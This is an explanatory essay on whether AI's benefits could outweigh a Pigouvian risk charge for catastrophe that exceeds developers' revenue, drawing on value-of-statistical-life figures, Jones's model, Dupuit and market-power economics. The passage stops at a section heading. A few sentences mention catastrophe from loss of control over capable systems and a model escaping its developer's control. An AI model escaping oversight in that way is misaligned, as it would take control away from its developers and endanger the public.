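# Do the benefits of AI offset a catastrophe charge larger than a developer's revenue?

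## What is an AI risk charge, and how can it exceed a developer's revenue?

An AI risk charge is a payment that an AI developer would make for the harm its work may do to other people, set equal to the expected damage. A government could collect it as a tax, a court could impose it as liability, or an insurer could build it into a premium. Most of the expected damage comes from the risk of a catastrophe that kills a large part of the population, such as one caused by an engineered virus or by loss of control over a very capable system. Governments already put money values on small risks of death when they write safety rules. Applying those values to even a 1% chance of such a catastrophe gives a charge of tens of trillions of dollars, far more than any AI company earns.

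Some people conclude that AI development should stop because they apply a revenue test, under which an activity should stop if its earnings cannot cover the damage it does. A more lenient alternative is a net-benefit test, under which an activity should stop only if its costs and damages exceed its benefits to everyone. The two tests can give different results because revenue leaves out part of what customers gain. For example, someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot but would pay up to $100 gains $80 a month, which economists call consumer surplus.

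### External harm and the Pigouvian charge

When smoke from a factory makes the neighbours ill, they bear a cost that isn't included in the factory's accounts or the price of its goods. Economists call this an external harm. A factory that doesn't pay for this harm has reason to produce more smoke than it would if it had to pay. In the early twentieth century, the British economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing such activities, and these charges are now called Pigouvian taxes.

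A Pigouvian charge on an activity equals its marginal damage, which is the damage done by one more unit. If one more tonne of smoke does $50 of harm, the charge is $50 a tonne. The charge does not by itself forbid emissions, so a factory keeps emitting wherever a tonne is worth more than $50 to it and cuts back elsewhere.

A catastrophe differs from smoke in that it probably will not happen. The charge then has to rest on expected damages, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size in money: a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion accident counts as $1 million. If a developer's work raises the probability of catastrophe from p₀ to p₁, and the catastrophe would do damage D, the developer owes

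(p₁ − p₀) × D.

The developer has to pay the charge in advance. Ordinary liability pays out after a catastrophe, so it is of little use if neither the courts nor the company survive.

### How governments value a risk of death

For deaths, D comes from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, expressed per death avoided. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. It is not the amount anyone would pay to escape certain death or accept in exchange for it. Economists estimate the VSL from choices such as buying a safer car or a smoke detector, and from the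 extra pay in dangerous jobs.

Current US figures are mostly above $10 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates, now gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services uses a central value of $14.1 million, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). Its central value rises to $15.6 million by 2035 because the department assumes that people pay more for safety as their incomes rise.

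The EPA's default value of a statistical life is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of the analysis. Fortune (2026) put the recent figure at about $11.7 million. Early in 2026, the agency stopped counting the dollar value of lives saved in some air-pollution rules. According to The Daily Beast, the change covers fine particulate matter and ozone. The agency's general guidance still uses the $7.4 million default.

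### From one person's risk to $34 trillion

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies these values to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes a value of $10 million per life and a 1% risk of death. Removing that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the US produces per person each year. For about 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion.

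The same risk comes to about $48 trillion at the health department's central value, and about $22 trillion and $73 trillion at its low and high estimates. These figures count only American deaths. A catastrophe that killed people everywhere would cost more, but how much more depends on how one values lives in poorer countries.

The $100,000 is more than a year's income of $85,000, but Jones argues that it buys protection for all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger falls somewhere in the next 10 to 20 years, the sum comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

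A better objection is that the risk may be too large for the VSL. The EPA describes its rules as changing people's risk of death by up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk over ten years is almost exactly that, at the edge of the range for which agencies use the VSL, and a 10% risk over ten years is well beyond it. For risks that large, the most people would pay to remove the risk can be far below their willingness to accept, the least money for which they would take it on, because only the first is limited by what they have. Multiplying a fixed VSL by a large probability ignores this gap, so the charge becomes less reliable as the probability rises.

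### What a risk costs and what is worth spending on it

Jones takes it as given that AI will be developed and works out how much a country should spend to make it safer. He did not propose a $34 trillion charge. How much the country should spend depends on the value of the lives at risk and on whether the spending makes AI any safer.

In his model, people choose how much of their income to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-time extinction risk that arrives at the end of a period. At baseline the period is ten years and the risk without any spending is 1%. Unlimited spending could remove half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones then approximates the best share of GDP to spend each year as

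share ≈ willingness to pay − 1/(ξT),

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate and T is the number of years in the period.

Jones first values a person's remaining life at about 180 times a year's consumption. He reduces this to about 120 by discounting later years slightly and by allowing for the ten fewer years a 40-year-old will have left when the danger arrives. Half of the 1% risk is removable, and 0.5% times 120 is 0.6, so people would pay 60% of a year's GDP to remove that half. He then subtracts a second term, 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, which leaves 40% of GDP. The approximation doesn't hold for an amount that large, because people giving up that much would feel each further sacrifice more, and each further dollar would remove less risk. The exact solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, roughly $4.6 trillion for the United States, which lowers the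 risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The result depends considerably on the assumptions. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk can be removed. It rises to 29.5% if people also care modestly about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

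Those zeros show why the charge must be calculated separately from the safety budget. In the model, safety spending is not worthwhile when ξT multiplied by the willingness to pay is below 1. At baseline the product is 3. If safety spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero, but the people exposed would still face a 1% risk of death and the expected damages would still be $34 trillion. A developer would therefore owe the full charge even if it could do nothing useful to reduce the danger. If it could halve its risk cheaply, doing so would halve its charge, which is the incentive a Pigouvian charge is meant to create.

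In slides from August 2025, Jones said it was easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, on reducing the risk. He also asked how AI laboratories could be made to take account of the risk they impose on others, and suggested a tax on the chips used to train AI models as one possibility.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The probability is the weakest number in the calculation. Jones did not estimate the 1% in his paper from data. He calls it a reasonable benchmark and treats it as conservative. To show that experts take the danger seriously, he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages were above 10%. The researchers answered in 2023, before any of today's leading systems existed, so the survey is now mainly a historical record. Its questions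 covered permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, but a charge for deaths should count only outcomes in which people die.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly with AI. That again covers more than mass death, so the figure would need adjusting before being multiplied by the value of a statistical life (VSL).

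There is no agreed method for choosing a single probability, but expected damages are proportional to it, so readers can substitute their own. At $10 million a life, each percentage point of risk to the US population adds $34 trillion to expected damages. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.01%, a hundredth of Jones's benchmark, still gets $340 billion.

### The charge beside the developers' sales

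Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year before (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, ABC News, 2026). By the end of October, sales were running at about $81 billion a year, according to the company's filings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

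OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still privately held, and its figures come from leaks. Its revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to an unnamed person quoted by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), put its sales at a yearly rate of about $50 billion at the end of September. The same report notes that Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners as its own, while OpenAI counts only its share in some channels. The two companies' sales are therefore not quite comparable, but they add up to about $130 billion a year.

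A charge of $34 trillion is about 260 years of those combined sales, but comparing a one-time risk with a single year's income is unfair to the companies. If the 1% risk builds up evenly over ten years, the charge is $3.4 trillion a year, or about 26 times their sales. The one-time charge can also be compared with a company's market value, which reflects all the future profits investors expect. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so handing over the entire company would cover the charge for a one-time risk of about 0.04%. Anthropic and OpenAI also had no operating profit to put toward a charge in the third quarter, when they made operating losses of $567 million and $10.9 billion respectively.

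The calculations so far assign all the risk from AI to one or two firms. A Pigouvian charge covers only the risk each developer adds, so it falls as that developer's share of the total shrinks. The table compares the charge with Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion a year, assuming a total risk from AI that builds up to 1% over ten years and a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million.

| Part of the 1% risk that one developer adds | Added one-time risk | Total charge | Charge per year | Compared with $81 billion of sales |
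|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1% | $34 trillion | $3.4 trillion | 42 times |
| A tenth | 0.1% | $3.4 trillion | $340 billion | 4.2 times |
| A hundredth | 0.01% | $340 billion | $34 billion | 0.4 times |
| A thousandth | 0.001% | $34 billion | $3.4 billion | 0.04 times |

The charge equals Anthropic's revenue if the company contributes about 1/40 of the total risk. If the total risk is 10%, that share falls to about 1/400. The claim that the charge exceeds revenue therefore depends on assumptions about both Anthropic's share of the risk and the overall risk from AI.

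That share is hard to determine, and the developers' shares need not add up to the total risk. If either of two laboratories would create the full 1% risk on its own, closing one leaves the risk at 1%. Each laboratory's marginal addition is therefore zero, and a strictly marginal charge would collect nothing from either, even though together they are responsible for all of the risk. A leading developer's marginal addition may also be larger than the risk from its own systems, because its progress can push rivals to hurry.

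### Break-even risk

Later comparisons need a way to put benefits and risks on one scale. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which expected damages equal a given benefit:

break-even risk = benefit ÷ (number of people × VSL).

At $10 million per life, the lives of all 340 million Americans are valued at $3.4 quadrillion. Dividing a benefit of $100 billion a year by that total gives a break-even risk of about 0.003% a year, or 1 in 34,000. The benefit would outweigh the expected deaths only if AI's yearly risk of killing all Americans were lower than that.

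Most estimates of catastrophe, however, describe a one-time risk, while benefits arrive every year. To compare the two, economists convert the yearly benefits into a single sum today by discounting, which counts later money for less. At a discount rate of 3%, $103 next year is worth $100 now, and a benefit that lasts for ever is worth its yearly amount divided by the rate. So $100 billion a year is worth $100 billion ÷ 0.03, or about $3.3 trillion, which is enough to offset a one-time risk of about 0.1%.

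| Yearly benefit | Break-even yearly risk | Break-even one-time risk at 3% | Break-even one-time risk at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| $100 billion | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| $1 trillion | 0.03% | 1% | 0.4% |

Kearsley gives values at 3% and 7% for the health department's analyses, and using 7% instead of 3% more than halves the risk that a lasting benefit can balance. How long the benefit lasts matters more. If the $100 billion a year stopped after ten years, it would be worth about $850 billion at 3% and would balance a one-time risk of only 0.025%. If it grew by 1% a year forever, it would balance about 0.15%. Using a VSL of $14.1 million instead of $10 million lowers every figure in the table by about 30%.

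By this yardstick, offsetting Jones's 1% benchmark requires a benefit to Americans of about $1 trillion a year, lasting indefinitely. That is nearly eight times the current worldwide annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

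## Does a charge above revenue show that the activity does more harm than good?

At Jones's 1% benchmark, the yearly charge for all the risk from AI is about 26 times the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the revenue test, that would be reason enough to stop. The test predates AI and works well for some dangerous activities but badly for others.

### The rule in Powell v. Fall

In *Powell v Fall*, an English case of 1880, sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road set fire to a haystack on adjoining land. The engine's owner had run it with reasonable care, but the court held the owner liable, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Lord Justice Bramwell reasoned that if the owner's reward from a dangerous machine will not pay for the damage it causes, using it is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

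There are good reasons for this rule. The person whose hay burned got nothing from the engine and had no reason to subsidise it. If the engine's customers gain a great deal, the owner can raise the price and let them pay for the fires. Revenue is also easy to check, whereas anyone running a dangerous business can claim that its customers would have paid far more than they did. In a similar case, Pigou argued that railways should pay for crops burnt by their sparks. Ruffin explains in *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy* that Pigou thought too many resources would otherwise go into railways.

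In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan rejects Bramwell's rule for AI, partly because developers would bear all the costs of their work without capturing all the benefits. The legal scholar Steven Shavell would solve this problem with subsidies.

The rule is weak because it assumes the owner can pass the cost of the damage on to customers. A seller that charges everyone the same price loses customers as it raises that price, so the most it can collect may be far less than the product is worth to the people who use it.

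### Dupuit's footbridge

The French engineer Jules Dupuit showed in *On the Measurement of the Utility of Public Works* (1844) that what people pay for something is only a lower limit on its value to them. Some of his colleagues had valued the roads of France at 500 million francs a year because people paid that much to use them. Dupuit replied that if better carriages halved the cost of transport, the same method would imply that the roads had become half as useful.

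Dupuit measured a thing's value by the most each user would give up to have it. His example was an imaginary footbridge that people cross 2,080,000 times a year for free. He imagined raising a toll one centime at a time and valued each crossing at the toll that would stop it. A toll of one centime stops 330,000 crossings, so those are worth about one centime each. A toll of two centimes stops another 294,000, and at 15 centimes nobody crosses. In total, the crossings are worth 102,000 francs a year.

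A toll of 5 centimes would raise 38,500 francs and leave the people who still crossed with a consumer surplus of 27,500 francs. The remaining 36,000 francs of benefit would be lost, because people would make 1.31 million fewer crossings. No single toll in Dupuit's table raises more than about 38,700 francs. So if the bridge cost 60,000 francs a year in upkeep and interest, a free bridge would leave the public 42,000 francs better off, but a company whose only revenue was a single toll would lose at least 21,000.

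Dupuit criticized people who exaggerated benefits just as strongly. He imagined a canal that lowers the price of building stone in a town from 20 francs a ton to 15, so that the town uses 30,000 tons a year instead of 10,000. The engineer Navier would have measured the benefit by comparing the cost of carrying each ton by canal with the cost of carrying it the same distance by road. Over 100 leagues, that gives a saving of 87 francs a ton, or 2.6 million francs in total. But nobody would have hauled the stone 100 leagues by road. Dupuit allowed 5 francs a ton for the first 10,000 tons and an average of 2.30 francs for the other 20,000, since many of the new buyers would have given up the stone if its price had risen by a franc or two. His total was 96,000 francs.

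Navier's mistake is easy to repeat when estimating the benefits of AI. If someone would have gone without a legal memo rather than pay a lawyer $2,000 for it, a chatbot's memo is worth less than $2,000 to them.

Dupuit admitted that nobody would ever know exactly what users would pay, but he thought that limits were often enough. Even if we cannot show that a bridge is worth 120,000 francs a year, we may be able to show that it is worth more than 80,000, which is enough to justify it if it costs less than that. This partly answers the complaint that only revenue can be checked.

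### A fixed charge can close a worthwhile product

An example shows how the same thing can happen to an AI developer. Suppose that 100 million people might use a product, and that the most they would pay falls in a straight line from $100 for the keenest to zero for the least interested. At a price of $20, the 80 million people who value it at more than that buy it, so revenue is $1.6 billion. The buyers' consumer surplus ranges from $80 to zero and averages $40, for a total of $3.2 billion.

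The firm has fixed running costs of $0.4 billion. It also owes a risk charge of $3 billion, however many people use the product, for a total of $3.4 billion.

| Price | Users | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Gain to society after costs and damage | Firm's profit after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 million | $0 | $5.0 billion | $1.6 billion | −$3.4 billion |
| $20 | 80 million | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.4 billion | −$1.8 billion |
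| $50 | 50 million | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.35 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| $80 | 20 million | $1.6 billion | $0.2 billion | −$1.6 billion | −$1.8 billion |

At $20 the product is worth $4.8 billion to its users and costs society $3.4 billion, so society gains $1.4 billion. But the most the firm can earn at any single price is $2.5 billion, at $50, so it can't pay the charge and closes.

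If the charge were $5 billion, the firm should close. Even if it gave the product away, users would get only $5 billion of value, while the costs and damage would total $5.4 billion.

The firm can survive a charge of up to $2.1 billion. At a price of $20, the product is worth having as long as the charge is below $4.4 billion. The two tests therefore disagree only when the charge is between these figures, because it would then shut down a product that does more good than harm.

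Any large fixed cost has the same effect, even if the product is harmless. Michael Spence explained in *Product Selection, Fixed Costs, and Monopolistic Competition* (1976) that a socially desirable product may not bring in enough revenue to cover its set-up costs, so no firm will supply it. In *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), Dixit and Stiglitz showed that such a product should exist if revenue and consumer surplus together cover its costs. Adding expected damages to the costs turns this rule into the net-benefit test, at least for a product that affects nobody else.

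### A charge that rises with use

Now suppose that the damage comes from use, at $30 per user, leaving aside running costs. At today's price of $20, the product has 80 million users, so it does $2.4 billion of damage and brings in $1.6 billion of revenue. Someone comparing those two figures would conclude that the product should be withdrawn.

But a firm that owes $30 for each user won't keep selling at $20. At $30, 70 million people still buy. Revenue is $2.1 billion, equal to the charge, and consumer surplus is $2.45 billion. The 10 million people who leave had valued the product at between $20 and $30, less than the damage from their own use, so losing them raises the net gain to society from $2.4 billion to $2.45 billion.

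The mistake was to compare the charge with revenue from before the charge existed. Once the firm has to pay, it raises its price and loses users, so both figures change. Under a charge of this kind, the product disappears only if the damage is more than $100 per user. In that case the harm from each person's use is greater than the product's value to that person, so the product ought to disappear.

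Bramwell's rule suits the traction engine because the risk of fire comes only from using the engine and grows with every mile on the road. The owner can add the expected cost of fires to the price of each load, and customers won't send loads that aren't worth the higher price.

Some of the risk from AI comes from its use, and some comes from the decision to build it. The chance that a customer gets help making a virus grows with the number of customers, and a developer can charge more for risky uses or refuse them. But Ramakrishnan points out that developers also run their most powerful models inside the company, mainly to speed up their own research, and that thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Those dangers exist before the first sale, and the damage from a model that escapes its developer's control doesn't depend on how many customers it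 had. Raising the price doesn't reduce this part of the charge, which therefore acts like the fixed $3 billion.

The division isn't complete, because sales fund the next model. Even a fixed charge falls if the developer makes its system safer.

Losses from fixed charges are therefore harder to interpret than losses from charges on use. If no price would cover the damage that each extra user does, that is good evidence against the product. But when a developer can't cover a fixed charge for the risk of having built the model, we still need to know how much its users gain.

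### Charging different customers different prices

The firm in the first example closes because it charges everyone the same price. With two prices, $67 for the most eager users and $33 for the next group, it could earn $3.33 billion, just short of the $3.4 billion it needs. With three prices ($75, $50 and $25), it could earn $3.75 billion and stay open.

On a straight-line demand curve like this one, the most that a firm can earn with n well-chosen prices is

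n ÷ (n + 1) × the value of the product to everyone who might use it.

That is half of the $5 billion with one price and three-quarters with three prices. If the firm could charge every user exactly what the product was worth to them, it would earn the whole $5 billion. It would then close only if the charge and its running costs together exceeded $5 billion, which is also when it would fail the net-benefit test. Dixit and Stiglitz noted that such perfect price discrimination would lead a market to the best outcome.

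Dupuit had seen this too. Two tolls on his footbridge, of 3 and 7 centimes, would raise about 54,000 francs, provided that the people willing to pay 7 centimes couldn't cross for 3. No single toll could cover the yearly cost of 50,000 francs, but the two together would. He applied the idea to French railways, and *The Engineering Connection*, a study of nineteenth-century pricing theory, credits him with showing that two prices could make a profit where one made a loss. Dupuit had also noticed how merchants separated customers they couldn't easily tell apart. They sold goods from the same barrel as fine, very fine, superfine and extra fine, and the rich chose the more expensive labels.

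AI companies do something similar with free versions, subscription tiers and separate prices for businesses. This lets them collect more of their product's value than a single price would, so a charge above their revenue is stronger evidence of net harm than it would be for Dupuit's toll company. They are still far from perfect price discrimination, since people on free versions pay nothing. No pricing scheme would capture the benefits to people who aren't customers. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations.

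### Charging a monopolist

The economist James Buchanan argued in 1969 that a charge for the full damage may be too high for a monopoly. A monopolist already keeps its price up by selling less than would be best for society. The charge makes it sell even less, and the loss to customers can be greater than the damage avoided.

If the firm in the second example had no competitors and paid no charge, it would set its price at $50, not $20. It would have 50 million users, who would get $3.75 billion of value and do $1.5 billion of damage, a net gain of $2.25 billion. If it had to pay for the full $30 of damage per user, it would raise its price to $65 and keep 35 million users. The net gain would fall to $1.84 billion, because the price was already well above the damage and the charge would drive away 15 million people who each valued the product at more than $50 and did $30 of harm.

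Without a charge, damage of $60 per user would total $3 billion, more than the revenue of $2.5 billion. The product's value to its users would still exceed the damage by $0.75 billion, and imposing the full charge would reduce that net benefit to $0.6 billion. The best charge would be $20 per user, a third of the damage. In this example, a full charge is better than no charge only when the damage is more than about $67 per user.

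Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, tested Buchanan's argument on the American cement industry, which has a few large firms in each region and emits a lot of carbon. They fitted a model to 25 years of data and simulated what the firms would do if they had to pay for their carbon emissions. In the simulation, some firms cut capacity and others closed, which gave the remaining firms more power over prices.

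In the published version of the study, the estimated best tax on a ton of carbon dioxide that does $45 of damage is only $15 in inland markets and $5 on the coasts, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*. Market power explains the low inland tax, since little foreign cement gets that far. On the coasts, buyers can also switch to imports, which escape the tax and pollute just as much. Adding a tax on the carbon in imports raises the best coastal tax to $25.

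In reply to Buchanan, Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann argued in 1984 that the gains from a full Pigouvian tax would usually be much larger than the losses from market power. Fowlie and colleagues found otherwise for the cement industry, but they also explain that the benefits of a full charge can overtake the losses as the damage from each ton grows. This matters for AI because the loss that Buchanan worried about can't be larger than the value that customers and the firm get from the product, while a catastrophe charge has no such ceiling. If expected deaths are valued at many times what the product is worth, a discount for market power would be a minor correction. The discount should also be smaller the more AI developers compete, because competition limits their power over prices.

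### Failing and passing both leave the question open

Even if the revenue test is unreliable, it does not follow that the product is worth the risk. Almost every product is worth more to its users than they pay, including products that ought to be stopped. The developer's defenders need to show that this extra value is at least as large as the difference between the charge and the developer's revenue.

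In the first example, the product was worth three times its revenue at a price of $20. The charge for the industry as a whole is 26 times revenue, so that ratio would be far too low. If demand followed a straight line, users would get 26 times what they pay only if the price were about $2 when the keenest user would pay $100. This is a rough guide to how much value the argument requires beyond what users pay, because demand for AI needn't follow a straight line, and a small number of users with very valuable uses could raise the total a great deal.

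The benefits are more likely to offset the charge for a developer that adds only a small part of the risk. Anthropic had a small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so its running costs took up all of its revenue, and only consumer surplus would be left to cover the charge. If that surplus were twice its sales, as in the example, it could cover the charge for about 1/21 of Jones's 1% risk, but not for a tenth of it. These figures depend on the made-up demand curve, but they show where measuring consumer surplus could change the answer.

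Passing the revenue test doesn't prove a net benefit either, partly because the charge may be too low. A developer can easily cover the charge for a 0.001% risk, but this doesn't show that the activity does more good than harm if the real risk is 1%.

The other reason is that a firm's revenue may come at the expense of its rivals. Suppose a second developer copies the $20 product exactly and takes half of the 80 million users. Its revenue is $0.8 billion. If its running costs and risk charge come to $0.7 billion, it makes a profit and passes the test. But its users are no better off, because they could have had the same product from the first developer, and society has taken on $0.7 billion of extra costs and danger. Spence recognised that this effect works against the shortage of products he had described. New firms count the customers they win as a gain and ignore the profits their rivals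 lose, so a market can also end up with too many products.

In Dupuit's version, a second company builds a bridge next to the first. The first company halves its toll to keep its customers, and twice as many people cross. The public gains from the lower toll, but Dupuit refused to count that as a benefit of the new bridge, because nobody crosses it and the authorities could have lowered the toll without building anything.

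## Which benefits may be set against expected deaths, and how many depend on one developer?

Anyone who weighs the benefits of AI against expected deaths should avoid overcounting those benefits, as Dupuit did with the second bridge. The same gain can appear in several statistics, and some gains would remain if the dangerous work stopped.

### Gains that count once, or not at all

A bookkeeper who pays $20 a month for a chatbot might use the time it saves to serve extra clients, who pay her $300. Her extra work adds $300 to GDP. She keeps $280 of that as consumer surplus, and the developer gets $20. An analyst who adds her $280 to the $300 in GDP counts the $280 twice and gets $580, though only $300 of new value exists. Similarly, a total may include a company's profits or its market value, but not both, because the market value already reflects the profits.

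Surplus and GDP overlap only partly. Someone who plans a garden with a free chatbot benefits but adds nothing to GDP. It is therefore safer to add up the gains directly than to rely on national statistics. The total is what users would give up to keep the product, minus what they pay, plus the developer's profit and any gains to other people.

Some private gains leave society no richer. If a trading program earns $1 million by reacting faster than other traders, and they lose $1 million, the money has only changed hands. Economists call this a transfer and don't count it as a benefit to society.

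A company's savings on wages are partly a transfer too. If a firm replaces a $50,000 employee with AI that does the same work and costs $10,000 to run, it saves $40,000 whether or not she finds another job. If she finds one at $45,000, she loses $5,000 and society gains $35,000. If she finds nothing and gets no value from her free time, society is $10,000 worse off, because the same work now requires $10,000 of computing and her labour goes unused.

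Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that cost-benefit analysis gives little useful guidance on tax and transfer programmes because it ignores the redistribution that is their purpose. That is a good reason to report AI's effects on inequality beside the total, but it doesn't justify adding shareholders' gains to the total and leaving out the matching losses.

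### The same people, in the same futures

The $34 trillion that follows from Jones's 1% benchmark covers only American lives. Anthropic and OpenAI sell worldwide, so counting the gains of all their users but only American deaths would bias the comparison in the companies' favor. Valuing the nearly 8 billion lives outside the United States at an average of $1 million each, purely as an illustration, would bring the total for all lives to about $11 quadrillion, compared with $3.4 quadrillion for Americans alone. AI's worldwide benefits would then have to be 3.3 times its American benefits to balance the same risk.

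People not yet born raise the same problem. At a 3% discount rate, a benefit of $100 billion a year forever is worth $3.3 trillion, but about 30% of that value arrives more than 40 years from now, and much of it would go to people who aren't alive today. If the charge values only the deaths of living people, it makes more sense to count about 40 years of benefits, worth $2.3 trillion, which lowers the break-even one-time risk from 0.1% to 0.07%. An estimate that includes the gains of later generations must also include what they would lose through extinction.

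Benefits that come after the dangerous period are worth something only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. With a probability p of a catastrophe that does damage D, and later benefits worth B, the expected net gain is

(1 − p) × B − p × D.

If the benefits (B) arrive only when there is no catastrophe, they equal the expected damage at a probability of p = B ÷ (B + D), where D is the damage a catastrophe would do. The simpler break-even formula, B ÷ D, counts the benefits in full. For $3.3 trillion of benefits and $3.4 quadrillion of damage, the two results are almost identical, but they differ more when the predicted benefits are enormous. If AI promised Americans gains worth as much as all their lives, $3.4 quadrillion, the simpler formula would accept a 100% chance of killing them, even though no one would be left to benefit. The fuller formula would accept 50%, which is still alarming.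 Benefits that arrive before any catastrophe can be counted in full.

### Which AI the gains come from

Suppose a program that reads X-rays saves 1,000 lives a year, a benefit of $10 billion at $10 million a life. If it is a small, narrow system trained only on medical images, hospitals could keep using it after work stopped on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so its benefit doesn't justify accepting the risk from those models. The same is true of a narrow driving system that prevents crashes. If the X-ray program runs on a frontier model, the part of its benefit that depends on such models is the value of the additional lives it saves compared with the best narrow substitute.

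A developer could also stop training more capable models and keep selling the ones it has. If most of the danger lies in the next generation of models, only the extra benefits of that generation can offset it. Today's consumer surplus is a poor measure of what users would lose if training stopped, because they would keep most of what they have now. It is a much better measure of what they would lose if existing services shut down.

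Other harms to outsiders reduce the benefits that can be set against expected deaths. If users gain $100 billion a year, but AI-assisted fraud costs its victims $10 billion and pollution from data centres does $5 billion of damage, $85 billion is left. Many analysts refuse to count a thief's gains, so they would subtract all the stolen money. Those who treat it as a transfer from victim to thief still have to subtract the victims' wasted time and what everyone else spends on precautions. Deaths already in the risk charge shouldn't be subtracted again.

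### What Circular A-4 requires

American agencies follow several of these rules, which appear in Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance on assessing regulations. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, but the office rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 original, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

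Under the 2003 circular, agencies leave transfers out of costs and benefits and discuss them separately. They focus on effects on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately. They must also consider a rule's ancillary benefits, which are good effects that are not its purpose, and its countervailing risks, which are new dangers it creates. In the circular's example, a fuel-economy standard for light trucks reduces refinery pollution because drivers need less fuel, but it may make the trucks less safe. Evidence about such side effects must meet the same standard as evidence about direct effects. Agencies give priority to side effects that could change which option ranks best, and they may skip minor or highly speculative ones.

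The circular applies to regulations, so costs and benefits are reversed. For a rule that halted frontier AI, the deaths it was expected to prevent would be the direct benefit, and users' lost surplus would be a cost. Deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure would be a countervailing risk, so an agency that considered only the catastrophe would not be following its own guidance. But the same standard of evidence applies to both sides, so someone who dismisses a 1% risk of catastrophe as too speculative cannot count a cure for cancer that rests on equally thin evidence.

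Such an analysis might have little effect at present. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal ten rules for every new one, with savings that exceed the new rule's costs. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the order in effect replaces weighing benefits against costs with a narrower comparison of costs and cost savings. Under that comparison, preventing deaths would not count in favour of a limit on AI.

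### Two developers and $100 billion

All of this concerns the benefits of AI as a whole, but a charge falls on particular companies. The benefits that depend on one company may be far smaller than the benefits its customers get from it.

A developer's counterfactual benefit is the benefit that would be lost if it stopped and the others carried on. Suppose two near-identical developers together give users $100 billion a year in consumer surplus, and either alone would give them $95 billion. If one closed, most of its customers would switch to the other, and users would lose $5 billion a year. Each developer's counterfactual benefit is therefore $5 billion a year, and the two add up to $10 billion. The other $90 billion would be lost only if both closed.

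The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the whole $100 billion between the two developers. It assumes that they arrive one after the other, and credits each with the average of what it adds over the possible orders. The first to arrive adds $95 billion and the second adds $5 billion, so each developer gets (95 + 5) ÷ 2, or $50 billion.

That is a reasonable way to share credit, but not to predict what happens when a developer closes. A regulator who expected the closure to cost users $50 billion would be wrong by $45 billion.

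The difference is closely related to the effect Spence recognised, in which a new firm counts the customers it takes from rivals as a gain. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston called this business stealing in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986). They showed that too many firms tend to enter a market if they sell the same thing, have some power over prices and must each pay a fixed cost to set up.

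A simple case gives an idea of the size of the problem. Demand is linear, each unit costs the same to make, and n firms each choose how much to sell. Firms enter until (n + 1)² = k, where k measures the size of the market relative to the set-up cost, but society does best when (n + 1)³ = k. If k is 64, seven firms enter and three would be best.

The result can reverse when products differ, because a new firm then offers customers something they couldn't get before and collects only part of its value. Near-identical chatbots are closer to the case where products are the same. The calculation also leaves out danger, and if every new developer adds a risk that it doesn't pay for, the best number of developers is even lower.

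### The risk that one developer adds shrinks too

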